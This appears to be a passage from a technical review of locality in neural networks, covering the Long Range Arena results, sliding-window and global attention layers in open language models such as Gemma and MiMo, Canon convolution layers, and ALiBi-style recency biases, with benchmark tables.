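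A rule that applied at any distance gave a different result. Human languages have rules like this, such as vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word must agree in some respect, whatever consonants come between them. Linguists often describe this by listing only the relevant sounds on a separate "tier", where distant vowels become neighbours. The version trained on tier-based rules learned the unlimited rule faster than it learned a rule with a fixed gap of two letters. It was also the only version that tended to handle the rule like harmony instead of counting positions.

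Whether a rule is local depends on which symbols count as neighbours. Elsner and Black cite a finding that 94% of the sound processes in one catalogue depend only on a short window of consecutive sounds. Many of the rest become local once we leave out the irrelevant sounds.

### From artificial languages to natural text

Artificial languages let researchers change the order of words while keeping the number of words and the total entropy fixed, which no comparison of existing languages can do. Experiments with them can therefore show that rearranging a text makes it harder to learn, but not how much of a language model's success on ordinary text is due to locality. Rearranging a real sentence disturbs its grammar and meaning as well as the distances between its words.

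The automata are further from natural text. Their states form a Markov process, which Lin and Tegmark rejected as a model of text because dependence in such a process fades too quickly with distance. Someya and colleagues note that more powerful grammars, such as those with nested phrases, might give different results. They also treated each sentence separately in their newspaper experiment, which left out dependence between sentences.

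### The Long Range Arena

The Long Range Arena, a benchmark from 2020, was meant to test dependence over much longer distances. Its six tasks have sequences of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements:

- deciding whether a film review is positive, reading one character at a time
- deciding whether one research paper cites another, also by character
- working out nested arithmetic expressions
- classifying greyscale CIFAR-10 images, one pixel at a time
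- Pathfinder, which asks whether a dashed line connects two dots in an image
- Path-X, the same task with larger images

The first transformers tested averaged about 54%, and S4 later reached 86%. This was surprising because a transformer can connect any two positions directly, whereas the influence of inputs in S4 decays with distance.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, argue that most of the benchmark's tasks do not require relating distant parts of the input. They trained CNNs with small filters on five of the tasks and compared the results with those of MEGA, a network that combines attention with a decaying average and had the best published scores.

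| Task | CNN, filter size 5 | CNN, filter size 61 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.0% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Research papers | 90.3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Arithmetic | 45.2% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| Pathfinder | 51.8% | 72.3% | 96.0% |

On the two text tasks, a CNN with filter size 5 nearly matched MEGA. After four layers, each position had received information from only eight characters on either side, a window of about three words. As with BagNet on photographs, small patches contain most of the information needed for the label. On Pathfinder, however, the same CNN was barely better than guessing.

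CIFAR-10 falls in between because the benchmark presents each image as a sequence of pixels, row by row. Vertically adjacent pixels are 32 places apart in this sequence, so patterns that are local in the image become spread out. Six layers with a filter size of 5 reach only 12 pixels in either direction, less than half a row.

Locality also helped because the training sets were small. Miralles-González and colleagues raised a transformer's average on the five tasks to 85.7%, compared with 86.3% for MEGA, by training it with altered copies of images, extra Pathfinder examples and similar measures for the other tasks. A network with unrestricted filters as long as the sequence reached 86.0% when trained the same way, so built-in decay was not essential once the network had more information to learn from.

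But the transformer did have some built-in structure. Its rotary position codes make attention depend on the displacement between two tokens and, according to Miralles-González and colleagues, favour nearby ones. With learned position codes instead, the average was only 69.5%. *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* also reports that adding a preference for smoothness and locality to attention narrows the gap on this benchmark.

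Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, closed most of the gap without any extra examples. They trained each network first to fill in hidden parts of the task's own inputs, then to predict the labels. For a transformer with rotary codes, this raised the average over all six tasks from 74.3% to 86.2%, while S4 improved only from 86.1% to 86.8%. The benefit remained when the total computation was the same, so longer training alone does not explain it.

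Pre-training a network to fill in missing characters or pixels teaches it which positions help to predict one another. This training replaced much of what S4's designers had built in by hand. After it, a much simpler linear recurrent network averaged 83.4% on four of the tasks, compared with 82.8% for S4 trained only on the labels. S4 benefited more from pre-training when Amos and colleagues used less training data.

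They also examined the filters that S4 learned during pre-training. On the film reviews, these were more local than the slowly decaying filters its designers had chosen. On Path-X, whose images are 128 pixels wide, the filters peaked at multiples of 128 steps. S4 had learned to connect pixels in the same column, although they are far apart in the sequence.

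## Local attention in current language models

Many current language models are transformers in which most layers use sliding-window attention. This sets a hard limit on how far away an input can be, whereas recurrent networks let older inputs fade. Only a few "global" layers can attend to the whole text. Sliding-window and global layers both use the same weights at every position, so comparing them separates the effect of locality from that of weight sharing.

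### The mask, the cost and the reach

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token $t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Comparing the query of token $t$ with the key of token $s$ determines how much weight the value of token $s$ gets in the average. With a window of $w$ tokens, the output is

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}\; v_s}{\sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}},$$

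where $d$ is the length of a query. Without a window, both sums start at the first token. A mask enforces the limit by setting every comparison outside the window to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. *SWGDN* (2026) draws the permitted connections as a diagonal band in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might read. With six tokens and a window of three, token 1 can read only itself, token 2 can read tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 can read tokens 1 to 3. From then on the window slides: token 4 can read tokens 2 to 4, token 5 can read 3 to 5, and token 6 can read 4 to 6.

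In a text of 100,000 tokens, a global layer compares the first token with one key, the second with two, and so on, for a total of about 5 billion comparisons. A layer with a window of 1,000 compares each token with at most 1,000 keys, for a total of at most 100 million comparisons, a fiftieth as many. Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the number of comparisons in the window layer and quadruples it in the global layer.

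Windows also save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. A global layer has to store them for all 100,000 tokens, while a window layer stores them only for the last 1,000. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives the dimensions of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 50 window layers and 10 global ones. At 32,768 tokens, the global layers need 2.5 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the window layers need about 0.8 GiB, and they would need 25 GiB if they stored keys and values for the whole text.

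Stacking window layers extends their reach, as it does in a CNN. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 24 window layers of 128 tokens each. Its theoretical reach was 3,072 tokens, but it was poor at recalling facts from long texts.

A longer theoretical reach doesn't solve the problem. *INTRA* (2026) describes versions of Llama-3.1-8B that were trained further to use windowed attention in all 32 layers. With windows of 4,096 tokens, information could in principle travel about 131,000 tokens. The model scored a perfect 1.000 at finding a fact hidden in 4,000 tokens of text, but only 0.111 at 32,000 tokens. To carry a fact across 30,000 tokens, at least eight successive layers have to pass it on. The tokens in between come before the question, so nothing in them indicates which fact the model will need.

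### Which open models mix local and global layers

Google's Gemma 2 alternated window layers with global ones. Gemma 3 changed to five window layers per global layer and a much smaller window (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Gemma 4 keeps that ratio in all but its smallest model, which has four window layers per global layer (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alternates the two kinds of layer, with a window of only 128 tokens (*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, 2026). *Graphical einops* (2026) gives the layer counts for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. Xiaomi describes its models in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

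| Model | Window layers | Global layers | Window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Half | Half | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1,024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 18 | 18 | 128 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | 39 | 9 | 128 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 50 | 10 | 1,024 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | 60 | 10 | 128 |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro handles texts of up to a million tokens, so a token in one of its window layers can attend to little more than a ten-thousandth of the longest inputs. Its image encoder also has window layers, some of which process the square patches of an image row by row and others column by column. This avoids the problem in the Long Range Arena's image task, where vertically adjacent pixels were far apart in the sequence.

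### Changing only the window or the ratio

Google says it chose the Gemma 3 design to save memory. In its tests on small models, perplexity barely changed when Google raised the number of window layers per global layer from one to seven, or when it shrank the window. At 32,000 tokens of context, the KV cache of a model with only global layers added 60% to its memory use. Using windows of 1,024 tokens in most layers cut this overhead to less than 15%.

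As with Mamba, however, a model with a good average loss can still recall distant text poorly. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, therefore also measured how well models use long contexts. They trained small transformers in which every second layer used global attention and the others used windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. The ordinary loss was nearly the same for all three window sizes and for full attention. On the long-context measure, the largest window was clearly the worst early in training, and the gap shrank as training continued. Keeping only one global layer in four also left the loss unchanged. It worsened long-context performance in the smallest models but not in larger ones.

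Xiaomi tested the window size on a much larger scale, with models of 32 billion parameters, all trained the same way. Most of the models with windows also had a "sink", a learned number in the denominator of the attention weights that lets a layer give little weight to every token in its window. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. RULER, NoLiMa and MRCR test how well a model uses long texts, and the last row averages results in mathematics, programming and science.

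| Test | All global | Window 128, no sink | Window 128, sink | Window 512, sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 89.4 | – | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| NoLiMa | 49.7 | – | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR | 32.5 | – | 34.4 | 19.6 |
| Reasoning | 42.4 | – | 46.3 | – |

The two window sizes did equally well on the exam questions, but the larger window was much worse on long texts. Cabannes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined windows with recurrent layers in models of 1.4 billion weights. Averaged over text lengths, a window of 128 beat one of 2,048 by 16 percentage points at finding hidden facts. The larger window was slightly better on short tasks, averaging 40.9% against 39.8%. Larger windows also reduced recall when the researchers combined them with global layers.

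Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". If a window of 2,048 tokens already contains nearly everything that helps to predict the next token, training puts little pressure on the global layers to learn to search further back. With a window of 128, they have to learn this early. To check this explanation, Qiao and colleagues measured how much each earlier token influenced the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B on long documents. The influence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back and levelled off at a low value beyond that. In their own models, the parts of the global layers that retrieve distant facts developed more slowly with the largest window. Limiting the finished models' global layers to about 2,048 tokens made them perform much worse on the long-context measure, while applying the same limit to the other layers had little effect.

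### Does a window ever beat full attention on equal data?

After the same training, the model with 128-token windows matches or beats the all-global model on every test in Xiaomi's table. Xiaomi suggests that a small window acts as an inductive bias that reduces overfitting, and that it leads to a clearer division of labour between local and global layers. But the all-global model apparently had no sink. Without a sink, the window model scored lower on MMLU than the all-global model, so the sink may account for some or all of the advantage. Comparing the two window sizes avoids this problem, because both models had a sink.

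Results for smaller models are mixed. Qiao and colleagues trained models with and without windows on about 100 billion tokens each. With 0.22 billion weights, windows of 128 tokens raised the RULER score from 25.1 to 35.3. With 0.66 billion weights, the score was 46.1 with windows and 47.2 without. Scores on short tasks were within a point of each other at both sizes.

Some results favour full attention. In Cabannes and colleagues' comparison at 1.4 billion weights, an ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 2.43 on code, compared with 2.52 to 2.55 for models that mixed window and recurrent layers and 3.04 for the model with only window layers. None of these alternatives had a global layer, so the comparison does not test the mixed designs in the table of open models.

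Another experiment by Cabannes and colleagues more cleanly separates a short window's effect on learning from the computation it saves. They trained a model with a window that switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens from one batch to the next, then used 2,048 for the last tenth of training. The finished model had the same architecture as one trained with a window of 2,048 throughout, and needed the same computation to run. Its perplexity was slightly lower (2.50 against 2.52), and it was far better at recalling distant facts. At 7 billion weights the perplexity gain was even smaller, but recall again improved greatly. Temporarily restricting attention to nearby tokens can therefore improve what a network learns, even if the restriction is gone when people use it. As in d'Ascoli and colleagues' conversion of CNNs into FCNs, the benefit comes from the restriction's effect on training.

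None of these tests replaced the window with an equal number of randomly chosen earlier tokens. They therefore cannot separate locality from sparse connectivity.

### When too little global attention remains

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) applied attention windows to trained models without retraining them. Each token could read only itself, the 59 tokens before it, and the first four tokens of the text. Trained transformers put unneeded attention on those first tokens and fail badly without them. The models kept 99% of their average score on six standard benchmarks. Most of the benchmark questions evidently require little distant context, so the result reflects the tests as much as the models, as BagNet's results on photographs did.

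The loss appeared in tasks that require a longer written answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 75.6% of mathematical word problems with full attention, 41.7% with a window of 512 tokens, and none with a window of 64. In one test with a window of 128, Llama-3.1-8B found a hidden fact 100% of the time in texts of 500 tokens but only 9% of the time in texts of 4,000. The models were not trained with windows, so these figures probably overstate the loss.

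Global attention in a few well-chosen layers can prevent most of this loss. In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) limited one layer of Qwen3-4B at a time to a local window and measured how much less probable the correct answers became. They then kept full attention only in the quarter of layers where this drop was largest. The resulting model scored 64.6% on a test of long-term memory, compared with 65.0% for one with full attention in every second layer. *INTRA* likewise reports a retrieval score of 0.923 when four layers kept fairly dense long-range attention, and 0.130 when a similar total amount was spread across 16 layers.

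More global attention is not always better, however. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a design in which some layers use fewer resources by reading summaries of earlier text. Raising the share of full-attention layers from a quarter to a half improved the model's general abilities but lowered its RULER score.

### Short convolutions

A window takes distant tokens away from a layer. Designers can also add a local path and leave attention free to read everything. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, proposed "Canon layers", which are convolutions with a filter size of four. Each number in a token's list $h_t$ receives a weighted sum of the same number in that token and the three before it:

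$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry has its own weight. The full design applies this operation at four points in every transformer layer.

Canon layers are motivated by a simple recall task. Suppose a text contains the pair A B, and A appears again later, where the model should predict B. The representation of the first A cannot contain information about B, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer typically solves this with two attention layers. The first copies A into the representation of B, and the second searches for a token that follows an A. A Canon layer can do the copying instead. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed at least 128 numbers to represent each token, while one with Canon layers worked with 16.

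Saving one layer cannot explain the largest gains. In another artificial task, the model had to follow a chain of links through a shuffled list without writing down intermediate steps. Canon layers let it follow two to four times as many links. Allen-Zhu proposes that networks learn one step first, then two, and so on, and that local mixing speeds up this progression. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned single steps equally fast, but those with Canon layers did much better on longer chains. Putting Canon layers only in the first block recovered a small fraction of the gain. Both findings fit the explanation without proving it. They also resemble Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues' results on hierarchical languages, where the CNN's advantage over the transformer appeared only in the later stages of learning.

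On real text, the benefit of Canon layers was at first mostly smaller than the variation between random seeds, in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, then compared transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion weights trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each pair of runs used the same data in the same order. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8 billion weights, Canon layers raised the MMLU score from 60.6 to 62.4 while adding less than 0.2% to the number of weights.

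This is good evidence that locality helps when training data is equal. However, the models with Canon layers also applied rotary position codes to only a quarter of the entries, while the other models applied them to all, so the gain can only be credited to the two changes together.

Allen-Zhu also measured how many fewer tokens a model with Canon layers needed to reach the other model's final MMLU score. With training runs of a trillion tokens, it needed 25% fewer at 1.3 billion weights, 32% fewer at 3 billion and 28% fewer at 8 billion. With two trillion tokens at 1.3 billion weights, it needed 37% fewer. The percentage would stay steady if locality reduced the data needed by a constant factor, as in some of the solvable models, but four measurements are too few to establish a trend.

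Canon layers helped less in networks that already mixed neighbouring tokens. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent designs that differ mainly in how they update their state. Without Canon layers, the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher on the 13 benchmarks. With them, the two were within 0.3 points of each other, so much of Gated DeltaNet's advantage may have come from local mixing. Both beat the transformers on these benchmarks. But local mixing does not replace global attention, as recurrent models of every size were worse than transformers at retrieving a birth year from a few statements interleaved with only 500 unrelated tokens.

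### Position schemes that favour near tokens

A model can also prefer nearby tokens without a strict cutoff. ALiBi, a scheme developed to help models handle texts longer than those in training, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance before the layer computes its attention weights:

$$\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(t-s).$$

The slope $m$ differs between attention heads. With $m = 0.1$, a token 50 places back has about 0.7% of the weight of an equally good match at the current position. With $m = 0.01$, it has 61%. The weight decays exponentially with distance, as in a recurrent network, but a strong enough match can outweigh the penalty.

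Researchers have tested such recency biases as models of human memory. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) reports that ALiBi made language models better at predicting how long people take to read each word, especially with a mixture of slopes, which may help a model track dependencies of different lengths. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that transformers trained on limited text learned language better but predicted reading times less well when given a memory that fades as human memory does. Better learning therefore need not come with a better fit to human reading, though the two studies used different forms of decay.

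ALiBi also has drawbacks. Allen-Zhu found that it did worse than Canon layers and reduced performance on texts of ordinary length. In models with window layers, the global layers may do best with no preference for nearby tokens. When Qiao and colleagues removed the position codes from the global layers of their 0.66-billion-weight model, its RULER score rose from 46.1 to 52.9, and its average on short tasks stayed the same. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) recommends a similar division for texts longer than those in training: a 4,000-token window for layers with rotary codes and unlimited reach for layers without them. Gemma 4 partly matches this division, with rotary codes on only a quarter of the entries in its global layers.

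### What deployed designs can show

The popularity of window layers is weak evidence that locality improves learning, because developers would use them to make models cheaper to run even if the models became slightly worse. For example, *Extending Puzzle* aimed to reduce the running cost of gpt-oss, so it looked for global layers that could switch to windows of 8,192 tokens with the least harm to long-context performance.

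Every model in the table keeps some global layers, even though developers have a strong reason to remove them, since they account for most of the memory at long contexts. The best window size is less settled. Google has stayed with 1,024 tokens and Xiaomi with 128.

Gemma 3 27B scored 66.0% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and Gemma 4 31B scored 96.4% with the same ratio of local to global layers and the same window size. Other changes in architecture and training evidently made a large difference, so comparing successive models cannot isolate the effect of the ratio or the window size.

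Windows may do so little harm because they remove connections that most of the network would hardly use. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) notes that even in models trained with full attention, many heads specialize in nearby text, while a few handle distant connections. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) compared the internal patterns of two window-based models, OLMo-3 and Tiny Aya Global, with those of full-attention models and found no noticeable difference. Vision transformers also learn local attention in some heads without being forced to.
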